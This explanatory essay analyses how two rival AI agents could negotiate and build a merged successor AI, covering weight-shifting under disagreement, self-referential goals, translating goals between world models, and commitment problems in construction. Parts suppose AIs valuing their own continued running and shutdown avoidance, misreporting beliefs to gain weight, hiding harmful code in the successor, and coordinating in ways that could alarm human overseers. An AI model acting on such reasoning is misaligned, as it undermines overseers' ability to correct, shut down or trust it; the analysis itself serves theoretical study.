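Since all these conditions make A and B forgo deals that both want, they may prefer to relax the rationality requirements on the successor. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if the successor's utility function can vary freely with the state of the world, which allows a policy that keeps each party's beliefs separate. He doesn't consider this a real solution, because many different pairings of probabilities and utilities would describe such a successor's behavior equally well, so its beliefs could no longer be inferred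 from its choices. When he adds enough structure to determine its beliefs, one party's beliefs again prevail wherever the parties' utilities are different enough. His objection matters to someone who wants the group to be a model Bayesian reasoner, but A and B want a successor that carries out the projects they agree on, and it doesn't need beliefs of its own to do that.

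## How the weights shift as evidence comes in

A successor can carry out every project that A and B both want if it keeps their beliefs separate. It calculates an option's value to A using A's probabilities and its value to B using B's, then adds the two results with fixed weights. If A and B each expect to gain 0.7 from a project, this successor also values it at 0.7, however opposed their reasons are.

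The initial weights are enough for decisions on the first day, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, proved that they have to change as the successor learns more. He derived the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and restated it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters*. After each observation, the successor has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to that observation. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over the successor's goals as well as its beliefs.

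### Betting on a cake

In the example from both papers, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice thinks it is 90 percent likely to be red and 10 percent likely to be green, while Bob thinks the reverse. Both know all this.

An even split is worth 20 to each. They can do better by telling the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, which is in effect a bet on its color. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

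No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27. The cake's color doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys eating it, so once the robot sees the cake, its choice depends only on the weights.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| exactly 1/3 | gives Bob the whole cake or splits it | at most 20 | 20 to 30 |
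| between 1/3 and 2/3 | splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| exactly 2/3 | gives Alice the whole cake or splits it | 20 to 30 | at most 20 |
| above 2/3 | gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

The ties need some care, because the robot could let the color break them. At a weight of 1/3, let q be the chance that it gives Bob the whole cake. Alice expects 20 if q = 0 for both colors and less otherwise, so she still falls short of 27. (The appendix of *Servant of Many Masters* prints q = 1 here, a slip that doesn't affect the proof.)

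A robot with shifting weights does make the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Since 0.9 is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake.

Under the same rule, the robot doesn't bet when Alice and Bob disagree only a little. If Alice were 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6, and the robot would still split it. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each. If their utilities were linear, so that half a cake was worth 15, the robot would bet the whole cake on any disagreement, however slight. With Alice 51 percent sure of red and Bob 51 percent sure of green, each would expect 15.3 from the bet instead of 15 from the split, even though one of them would get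 no cake.

### Why the weights have to move

The proof starts from the geometric argument for weighted sums, which never required A and B to share their beliefs. Each axis of the graph measures what one party expects by its own lights. Any Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

$$w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$$

where E_A is an expected value under A's prior and E_B is one under B's. A policy here is a complete plan, which specifies what the successor does after every possible series of observations.

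Critch then turns this into a problem for a single agent. Before the successor starts work, somebody tosses a biased coin and hides the result. With probability w_A, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts, and with probability w_B, the same holds for B. The agent's expected utility is exactly the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy for A and B is also optimal for this agent.

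A single agent does best by choosing, at every step, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has seen. What it has seen is also evidence about the hidden coin. If o stands for all the observations so far, and P_A(o) for the probability that A's prior gave them in light of the successor's own actions, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the coin favored A is proportional to w_A P_A(o). The successor should therefore choose the action a that maximizes

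$$w_A P_A(o)\, E_A[U_A \mid o, a] + w_B P_B(o)\, E_B[U_B \mid o, a]$$

If A and B have the same prior, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. The proof also works for three or more parties.

The coin is only a device for the proof, but it explains how the successor avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem. The successor's utility function depends on the coin, so its beliefs and goals can't be separated. Critch suggests that when the weights shift, an agent that combines several outlooks in this way might feel that it is discovering from evidence which values are correct. He compares this to human morality, since many people report that moral questions have answers they can find by observing the world.

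### How fast control changes hands

Suppose A and B start with equal weights and the successor watches a series of coin tosses. A is convinced that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and B is convinced that it is fair. Each head multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The table shows the weights after 100 tosses and how the successor would then divide 100 units of resources.

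| Heads | Odds | A's weight | A's units, logarithmic utilities | A's units, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 to 1 for B | 0.11 | 11 | 2 |
| 55 | about even | 0.50 | 50 | 49 |
| 60 | 7.5 to 1 for A | 0.88 | 88 | 98 |
| 65 | 57 to 1 for A | 0.98 | 98 | over 99 |

If A is right, 60 heads in 100 tosses is the typical result, and A ends up with most or nearly all of the resources. B agreed to this willingly because it expected about 50 heads. Luck matters a good deal over 100 tosses, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time still produces 55 heads or fewer in almost one series out of five. Over 1,000 tosses luck hardly matters, and 600 heads put the odds above 500 million to 1 in A's favor.

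Such extreme odds arise because A and B are both dogmatic. Suppose instead that A gives a probability of 0.7 to the biased coin and 0.3 to the fair one, while B does the opposite. The odds never go beyond 7 to 3 in either direction, however many tosses the successor sees, because neither party ever assigns the data more than 7/3 times the probability that the other does. An AI that wants to protect its weight should therefore keep an open mind about anything the successor might observe.

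In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) programmed an agent to act for two parties on a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks that each move has a 20 percent chance of sliding the agent onto the wrong square.

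On a lake without slips, the agent sets off toward goal 2. Each successful move multiplies the odds in the first party's favor by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, the odds have risen about sixfold, and the agent turns around and heads for goal 1. On a slippery lake, the first move goes wrong. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight drops to zero permanently and the agent heads for goal 2.

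The researchers also ran 100 simulations from every position along the two routes to estimate how much reward the losing party would expect, since a party that expects little may be tempted to end the cooperation. The second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned around and then fell steeply, while the first party's collapsed after the first slip. The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the environment is tiny and the agent worked out its policy in advance from the two parties' models. It also leaves open the larger question of whether real disagreements between AIs would look like the dogmatic coin bet or the open-minded one.

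### Syndicates and markets

Economists had the core of this result half a century earlier. In 1968 Robert Wilson published a theory of syndicates, groups that make a risky decision together and share the payoff, though their members may disagree about the odds. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already solved a special case with decisions over time, in which the group acts like one individual whose probabilities combine those of its members. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe*, writes out the general rule. In each possible state of the world, an efficient group maximizes the sum of its members' utilities, each multiplied by that member's weight and by the probability that member gave to the state. These products of weight and probability are the weights in Critch's formula, for a single decision.

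If A and B have logarithmic utilities and equal weights, and A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1, A gets 90 of every 100 units in state 1 and 10 in state 2. In deciding how much risk to take with the total, the pair behaves like one agent that gives state 1 a probability of 0.5, the average of their beliefs. So a merged agent can look from outside as though it had a single averaged belief, even though A and B have bet on the state and their shares depend on which one occurs.

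This doesn't hold for most other utility functions. Gollier shows that the beliefs of members who tolerate more risk generally count for more, because those members carry more of the risk, and that the group's apparent probabilities can change with its wealth. Wilson's main result was that members who disagree can form a syndicate only if their contracts are linear, meaning that each member's payment rises in a straight line with the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects this by showing that linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary. A group does need them if it wants to form a syndicate whatever its members believe.

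Markets shift influence in much the same way. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders with logarithmic utilities and equal patience who can buy securities that pay out in one state only. Each trader puts more money on the states it considers more likely. After every payout, the traders' shares of total wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in rival theories would, and prices are the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If one trader has the correct beliefs and the others don't, its share tends toward 100 percent. If nobody is correct, the share of the trader closest to the truth tends toward 100 percent, and prices remain wrong even in the long run.

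Blume and Easley's other paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (2006), is more closely related to mergers because it covers every Pareto-optimal allocation, whether or not a market produced it. They prove that only beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. The shape of the utility functions doesn't matter, as long as the first few units of consumption are valuable enough. Other things being equal, traders who learn from evidence and don't rule out the truth do better than those who fail to.

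These results fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet on everything. A merger resembles a complete market because the successor can make its decisions depend on anything it observes, so A and B can't count on this exception to protect whichever of them is wrong. Rapid growth in resources might still protect that agent. *The Market Organism* assumes in its proofs that total resources stay below some limit, and notes that its conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. A successor that spreads through space could gain resources that quickly, at least for a while.

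### Patience works like accuracy

The weights also move if A and B differ only in patience. An agent's discount factor is the number by which it multiplies the value of a benefit that arrives one step later. Suppose A's is 0.95 and B's is 0.99. At step t, the successor should multiply A's weight by 0.95 to the power t and B's by 0.99 to the power t, so B's relative weight grows by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{50} \approx 7.9$$

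in 50 steps. Nobody has been proved wrong about anything. A cares less about later steps than B does, so both gain if A sells its later influence for more resources early on.

Patience can even make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. They prove that every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. Suppose the successor sees one coin toss at each step, and A correctly believes that heads comes up 60 percent of the time, while B is certain that the coin is fair. B's patience adds about 0.041 per step to the logarithm of its relative weight, and its mistake subtracts about 0.020. After 100 steps, B's weight is typically about 8 times A's.

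Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what happens to an agent that ignores this shift. The agent serves two goals and can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted values gives:

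- 1.00 for playing forever;
- 3.00 for working forever;
- 3.20 for playing once and then working forever;
- 3.18 for playing twice and then working forever.

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. If it uses the same weights the next day, it gets the same result and puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan on the list.

The remedy is to multiply each weight by its own discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. One more day of play before work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

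The successor's reward for an action therefore can't depend only on the current situation. A day of play counts for less on the tenth day than on the first, even if nothing else has changed. The merged reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it requires a record of the past, even though each party's own reward is Markovian. For this record, the successor needs only one extra number for each party.

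Pitis worries that such an agent would let first-day preferences override all later ones, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which keeps pulling the weights back toward their starting values. This makes more sense for a system that serves successive generations than for A and B, because A would regain influence it had already traded away, so B would offer less for it.

### What the result assumes

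Critch's theorem requires two agents, Alice and Bob, to have common knowledge of each other's priors. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither changes their own beliefs as a result. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* leaves the terms of such a trade as an open problem.

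The theorem also doesn't give the parties a reason to report their priors honestly. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, one referee hopes that it does, because a party that misreports its beliefs will predict badly and its weight will fall. Another doubts that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

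Under this rule, an agent loses by exaggerating its confidence but can gain by understating it, as the logarithmic example shows. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.1, and each gets a share of 100 units equal to its final weight. If both report honestly, the deal is worth as much to A as 72 certain units. If A exaggerates and reports 0.99, the value falls to about 58. If A understates its confidence and reports 0.64, the value rises to about 77, because A loses much less in state 2 and gives up little in state 1.

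The theorem also assumes that the successor remembers everything. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives an example of what a successor could lose by forgetting. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild and Bob that it is severe, and somebody who sees only these updated beliefs has no reason to trust Alice or Bob more. But Alice had originally given an outbreak a probability of 0.1, while Bob had given it a probability of 1. If they had merged beforehand with equal weights, her weight would now be 1/11 and his 10/11. A running total of the weights would preserve the difference, even if the successor forgot the individual observations.

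Yang's point about whom to believe is easy to accept, but it is harder to accept that the better forecaster should also get more of what it wants. Pitis objects that this arrangement is wasteful if the successor knows more than its makers. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can see that the bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20. Pitis concludes that the parties should try to agree on probabilities first. A similar concern arises in markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for comparing market structures when traders' beliefs differ, and in some circumstances that criterion favors limits on trade.

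This advice is sound but limited. If the robot can prove what it knows before they sign, neither party will want the bet. If they still disagree afterwards, the bet is a case of Mongin's spurious unanimity, and the parties themselves have no reason to give it up.

Critch's model makes two further assumptions about the machine itself. It treats the successor as separate from its environment, which is wrong if others can copy or simulate it. Someone who can predict the successor's response to a threat may choose the threat accordingly, and Critch warns that the parties could unwittingly build a successor that is open to extortion. The model also ignores logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as the result of a long, unfinished calculation. A and B could disagree about the result and bet on it, but the proof's use of Bayes' rule assumes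 that agents have already worked out everything their beliefs imply.

Dai suspects that, logical uncertainty aside, the argument doesn't apply to agents that follow updateless decision theory, though he adds that he hasn't spent much time on the question. An updateless agent chooses the policy that its prior rates highest and keeps to it, instead of reassessing its options with updated probabilities. Two such agents could build a successor that maximizes the sum that Critch's proof starts with, and the weights in that sum would never change. The successor would still give Alice the whole cake if it turned out to be red, because that is part of the policy with the highest sum. But if Bob is updateless too, he would still consider the policy a good deal, because he judges it by the beliefs he held before anyone saw the cake.

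## Goals about oneself and goals stated in different world models

A weighted sum requires two utility functions that assign numbers to the same outcomes. If A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, both can score the same final state of the universe. But goals such as "that I survive" and "that I hold resources" mean something different for each agent, so they can't go into the sum unchanged. The sum is also hard to form when A and B model the world so differently that the outcomes A cares about don't appear in B's model at all.

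### Replacing "I" with a name

An indexical goal is one that refers to the agent who has it. The corresponding kind of belief is a self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as a belief about one's own position in the world rather than about what the world is like. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis showed that desires can also be self-locating. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which he is. If one of them wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, no ranking of worlds could express his wish, because their world contains both gods. Harsanyi's theorem uses rankings of outcomes, so it can't represent such a wish.

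The solution is to replace "I" with a name. Suppose two copies of one program compete for 100 units, and the program's goal is "maximize the resources I hold." The program contains a function V(o, i), which gives the number of units that agent i holds in outcome o. If copy 1 holds x units and copy 2 holds the rest, their utility functions are

$$U_1(o) = V(o, 1) = x, \qquad U_2(o) = V(o, 2) = 100 - x$$

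Skalse (2018) points out in *Two agents can have the same source code* that agents running identical programs can have directly opposed goals when their goals refer to themselves. So if agent A inspects agent B's code and finds an exact copy of its own, B may still be a rival. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares this to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong." Their creeds differ once each replaces "my country" with the country's name.

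If the copies skipped this step, the merger would fail. The average of two identical goals is the same goal, so the successor would also maximize "the resources I hold," with "I" now referring to the successor, and would keep all 100 units for itself. A commenter on Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) likens an agent's way of pointing at itself to a file offset, a number that marks a position in one computer's stored data and would point to different data on another computer.

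### What the name refers to

The name needs a definition, and different definitions lead to different decisions. Armstrong shows this with a coin toss that determines how many copies exist. If the coin lands heads, only one copy exists, equally likely to be copy 1 or copy 2. If it lands tails, both exist. Without knowing the result, each existing copy can pay X pounds for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Copy 1 is selfish, which could mean either of two things:

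- It cares only about copy 1. Its expected gain is ¼(−X) + ½(1 − X), so it buys at any price below about 67 pence.
- If only one copy exists, it cares about that one, whichever it is. Its expected gain is ½(−X) + ½(1 − X), so it buys only below 50 pence.

Armstrong calls the first kind of agent physically selfish and the second psychologically selfish. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

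The timing of the rewriting also matters. In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, an agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to pick the 2 units, but afterward a chooser that cares only about its own pleasure will take the 1. The agent therefore has a reason to change its goals before the copying. It could weight each future copy's pleasure by its chance of becoming that copy. Both copies would then want to maximize the same sum and would have nothing to bargain over. If each copy instead waits until after the copying to rewrite its goals so that they refer to itself by name, the copies' goals will conflict.

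An agent that doesn't foresee the copying can't do this. Updateless agents avoid the problem only because their utility functions rank whole worlds. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai acknowledges that this assumes agents have no indexical goals, and that humans seem to have them.

To merge, A and B need only settle on their own definitions before they bargain. B has to know A's definition, because it determines what the successor must do to satisfy A, but B doesn't have to find it sensible.

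### Agents that lose by shutting down

Naming the agent allows "that A keeps running" to be included in the sum of utility functions, but an ordinary merger shuts A down, so that goal fails. A can still assign a value to outcomes in which it no longer runs. *Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) argues that people also have preferences about worlds in which they never existed, such as wanting the Axis to lose the Second World War even if they would then not have been born. The bargain depends only on what counts as A running under A's utility function, not on whether A "really" survives.

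Suppose the winner of a war destroys the loser, and A and B each value their own continued running at s points, where one unit of resources spent on their other goals is worth one point. War is then worth 48 + 0.6s points to A and 32 + 0.4s to B. If both shut down when they merge, each needs the successor to spend at least that many units on its other goals to do as well as it would in a war. Together they need 80 + s units, but only 100 exist. Each point of s therefore narrows the range of acceptable deals by one unit, and no acceptable deal remains once s exceeds 20.

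The range reopens if the successor keeps a copy of each party running. In the table, each copy is assumed to use 1 unit and fully satisfy that party's goal.

| Value of running (s) | Units for A's other goals if both shut down | Units for A's other goals if both copies run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 to 68 | 48 to 66 |
| 10 | 54 to 64 | 44 to 72 |
| 20 | exactly 60, with no gain for either | 40 to 78 |
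| 30 | no deal | 36 to 84 |

If the merged system keeps copies of the original agents running, agents that value their own running have more room for a deal than agents that don't, because the merger guarantees they will keep running and war puts that at risk.

B may want to preserve A even if only A values A's continued running. If A values it at 10 points and is shut down, the Nash solution gives A 61 units, partly as compensation, and leaves B with 39. If the successor instead spends 1 unit on running A's copy, A gets 55.5 units and B gets 43.5. Both are better off, since A's units and its continued running are worth 65.5 points to it in total. A gains by exaggerating how much it values running if it will be shut down, and by understating it if it will be preserved.

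Whether a copy is enough depends on how A's utility function defines A's survival. If it counts only the original machine, a copy elsewhere adds no utility, and the successor has to keep that machine on. If it counts running time, a stored copy adds no utility until someone starts it. If it counts only whether the copy runs, regardless of speed, the successor can save resources by running it extremely slowly. In Dai's alternative, the parties rewrite themselves to share one utility function instead of building a third AI. This avoids the shutdown, but it helps A only if A's utility function still counts the rewritten program as A.

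More resources can't compensate an agent for being shut down if it cares only about running. If A and B are both like this, war gives A a 0.6 chance of getting everything it wants and B a 0.4 chance, while shutting down gives them nothing. The lottery that worked for Dai's paperclips and staples AIs doesn't help here, because if exactly one agent survives a war, drawing lots for survival at the same odds is worth no more than fighting. Keeping both running gives each everything it wants.

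### Agents that want to hold resources

If A's goal is "that A holds resources", a successor that took it literally would have to restart A and return A's units, so the merger would only be a roundabout way of enforcing a division of resources.

A milder version of the goal leaves room for compromise. Suppose a unit is worth 1 point to A or B if that agent controls it, and 0.8 points if the successor uses it on the agent's behalf. War is still worth 48 points to A and 32 to B, since the winner controls what it wins. If both hand over everything, A needs 60 units and B needs 40 to match war. That uses all 100 units, so neither can gain without making the other worse off than war would. If each instead keeps 20 units and the successor manages the other 60, any deal that gives A between 55 and 65 units, including the 20 it keeps, is at least as good as war for both.

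However, reserved shares weaken the merger's main advantage, because A can use its 20 units against the successor or B. A running copy is a smaller risk if the successor controls its machine, but the copy may still try to influence events. *Servant of Many Masters* leaves this case to future work. In its model, the parties' involvement ends when they choose the successor's policy, although the paper notes that real parties usually go on existing in the successor's environment.

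### Carrying a goal into another model of the world

Even a goal that mentions no agent may be stated in terms that the successor doesn't use. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. Designers could avoid this by defining goals in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc objects that readings are only a proxy for what the designers want in the world. In a merger, such a goal is also indexical, because it concerns one particular agent's readings.

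His own method translates the goal. A model, in his setting, is a finite list of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the sensors show in each state. The translation is a map φ that assigns every state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

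$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \varphi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new one. With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, if the agent uses φ to translate a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and uses ψ to translate the result back, it should get roughly the prediction the new model makes directly. The predicted sensor readings should match as well. A computer program starts from random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the mismatch.

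He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The table shows how much each new square is worth to the agent under three possible goals.

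| Goal in the four-square model | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the second square | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal, which de Blanc gives his agent, carries over as one would hope. The other two have no obviously correct translation, so the parties to a merger may also disagree about how to translate them. Suppose A has the four-square model and wants the successor to stand on the second square, while B has the five-square model and wants it on the middle one. A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Under de Blanc's map, the second square scores 0.6 and the middle square scores 0.6 × 0.503 + 0.4, or about 0.70, so the successor chooses the middle square, as B wants. If A insists that the middle square is really its old third square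 and worth nothing to it, then with the same weights the middle square scores only 0.4 and the successor chooses the second square.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. The program found several solutions depending on where it started, so A and B could run it separately and get different translations. He reports that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but an agent that starts in the middle square and translates its position both ways gives that square a probability of only 0.28.

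The method also considers only how states behave, not what they are called. Suppose a sealed crate contains either paperclips or thumbtacks, and no action or sensor could reveal which. A map that swaps the two possibilities then fits just as well as the correct map, but it turns a wish for paperclips into a wish for thumbtacks. More computing power wouldn't help, because the part of the model that the method uses doesn't contain the information needed to tell which map is correct.

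### Letting each party keep its own model

Critch and Russell's theorem about shifting weights doesn't require a translation between the parties' world models. In *Servant of Many Masters*, the two models have to agree only on which actions the successor can take, which observations it can receive and how many steps it will act for. Each party defines its utility function on its own set of states. The combined model contains both sets and labels each state with the party it belongs to. Since the successor evaluates each action separately in each party's model, it never has to decide which of B's squares corresponds to A's second square.

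This removes the dispute over the middle square, but it severely penalizes an agent whose model is outdated. Suppose the corridor has five squares, and the successor starts at the left end and takes three steps to the right. A is certain that there are four squares, so it predicts that the successor will see the right end. The successor instead sees neither end. A had ruled this out, so its weight falls to zero permanently, even though its goal of standing on the second square still makes sense in a five-square corridor.

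A can avoid this by spreading its prior over many possible models, but it then needs a utility function for each of them. De Blanc recommends much the same for a single agent. Its programmers would state the goal in one model and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. So the translation problem returns, but it is easier because A can choose its own translations and B doesn't have to agree that they are correct.

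A still can't prepare a translation for a model that nobody has thought of yet. If the successor discovers better physics than either party knew, it will have to extend A's goals to the new model using some general procedure that A left behind. The shared list of observations poses a similar problem, because the successor may have sensors that A never had, and A's model must assign probabilities to their readings from the start. A preserved copy of A could help with both problems if the successor had a reason to consult it and A's goals gave the copy no reason to lie.

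## Building the successor and checking it

Suppose A and B have agreed on everything so far: the weights, the treatment of their different beliefs and the exact meaning of each goal. They still have only a plan. Defenders of mergers describe the rest in four steps:

1. The two AIs agree on a design for the successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
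4. Both originals shut down.

Each step gives at least one of the two agents a chance to cheat. The defenders reply that A and B can arrange the steps so that any deviation helps the other side. Whether they can depends on why bargains between enemies fail.

### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both could do better by settling. In his model, as in the war between A and B, fighting harms both sides, so if they can divide the prize and neither enjoys risk, some settlement is better for both than war. He finds two convincing reasons why they might still fail to settle. One is private information that each side has reason to lie about, as A and B do when they report their war payoffs. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to war, but at least one would gain by breaking it and the other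 knows this.

Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. The threat of retaliation doesn't help, because the victim would be dead.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If a war leaves 80 of the original 100 units, a surprise attack is worth 60 units to A and 44 to B. Those add up to more than 100, so under any division at least one of them gains by attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, since European leaders in 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. His reasoning may not apply to AIs, which could attack each other much faster than armies can.

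Dai has an example that shows why a lottery doesn't solve the problem. A strong country would conquer a weak one with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with the weak country surrendering on nine of the ten numbers. But if the strong country loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway. The weak country's risk of conquest is then

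$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$$

and it would have done better to fight at the start. Surrendering in return for compensation doesn't work either, because the conqueror can take the compensation back.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) extends the point to prizes that can't be divided. Even then, a lottery with the same odds as a war but none of the damage is always better for both sides. Fearon had listed indivisible prizes as a third, weaker explanation for war, but Powell argues that they are really another commitment problem. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

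### Agreeing on a design

During the first step, the side that is growing stronger gains by stalling. Suppose the talks will last so long that B's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 to 0.7. War will then be worth 56 units to B, so A can get at most 44 from any settlement. A can expect 48 by attacking today. B may sincerely promise not to use its new strength, but A has no reason to rely on that promise once B is stronger.

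This is Fearon's account of preventive war, in which the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Powell shows that surprise attacks, growing rivals and concessions that strengthen the recipient all break bargains in the same way: power shifts in a single step, and the shift is worth more than peace would save. In both examples with A and B, the odds shift by 0.3, which is worth 24 units, while peace saves only 20.

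As a remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising side give away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals make matching territorial gains. B could likewise stop expanding during the talks or send everything it acquires to the construction site, if A can verify that it does.

A long negotiation could also make human overseers suspicious or give someone else time to develop a more capable AI, as Gatlen points out in a 2025 response to "AI 2027", a scenario in which two rival AIs build a joint successor.

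### Building it where both can watch

Dai thought a new machine would be much easier to check than an existing rival. If B sends A its source code, A can read the program but can't tell whether B's machines run it. If A and B build the machine together, they choose the parts, load the program themselves and watch it start. They also need to check it only once, during construction, whereas the owners of two merged corporations have to keep monitoring the managers.

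If A and B build the successor together, they know which program it runs, but they still have to work out what that program will do. *Constructability*, an online essay about building advanced AI out of readable code, warns that it is hard to audit code from an intelligent author one doesn't trust. It cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. The more capable party will usually write most of the successor's code, and so will have the best opportunity to do this.

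If the successor is a neural network, there is little code to read. A and B can inspect the training data and the training procedure, but they still have to find out what goals the training produced.

Governments that distrust each other face an easier version of this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. It emphasizes verification because the parties don't trust each other. The scale of training depends on chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure, but nobody has a comparable way to measure what an AI wants.

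### Transferring the resources

The third step is safer than it looks, provided that the successor works as agreed. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resources in use. Both transfer the same percentage of their holdings to the successor at each stage, and if one attacks, the successor fights for the other.

| Share transferred | A still holds | B still holds | Successor holds | A's chance if it attacks | B's chance if it attacks |
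|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 15 | 10 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Under the Nash solution, the merger is worth 58 units to A. An attack is worth 48 to A at the start, 24 at the halfway point and 12 when three quarters of the resources have changed hands. Each transfer therefore makes the next one safer, because the successor gradually becomes the enforcer that the agents lacked.

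The danger comes from resources in transit, which nobody can use. If B sends 20 units at once, A briefly has 60 of the 80 units in use. This raises A's chance of winning to 0.75 and makes an attack worth 60 units, more than the merger. If B sends only 10 units, an attack is worth about 53, and A does better by keeping the deal. So the transfers have to be small, especially at first.

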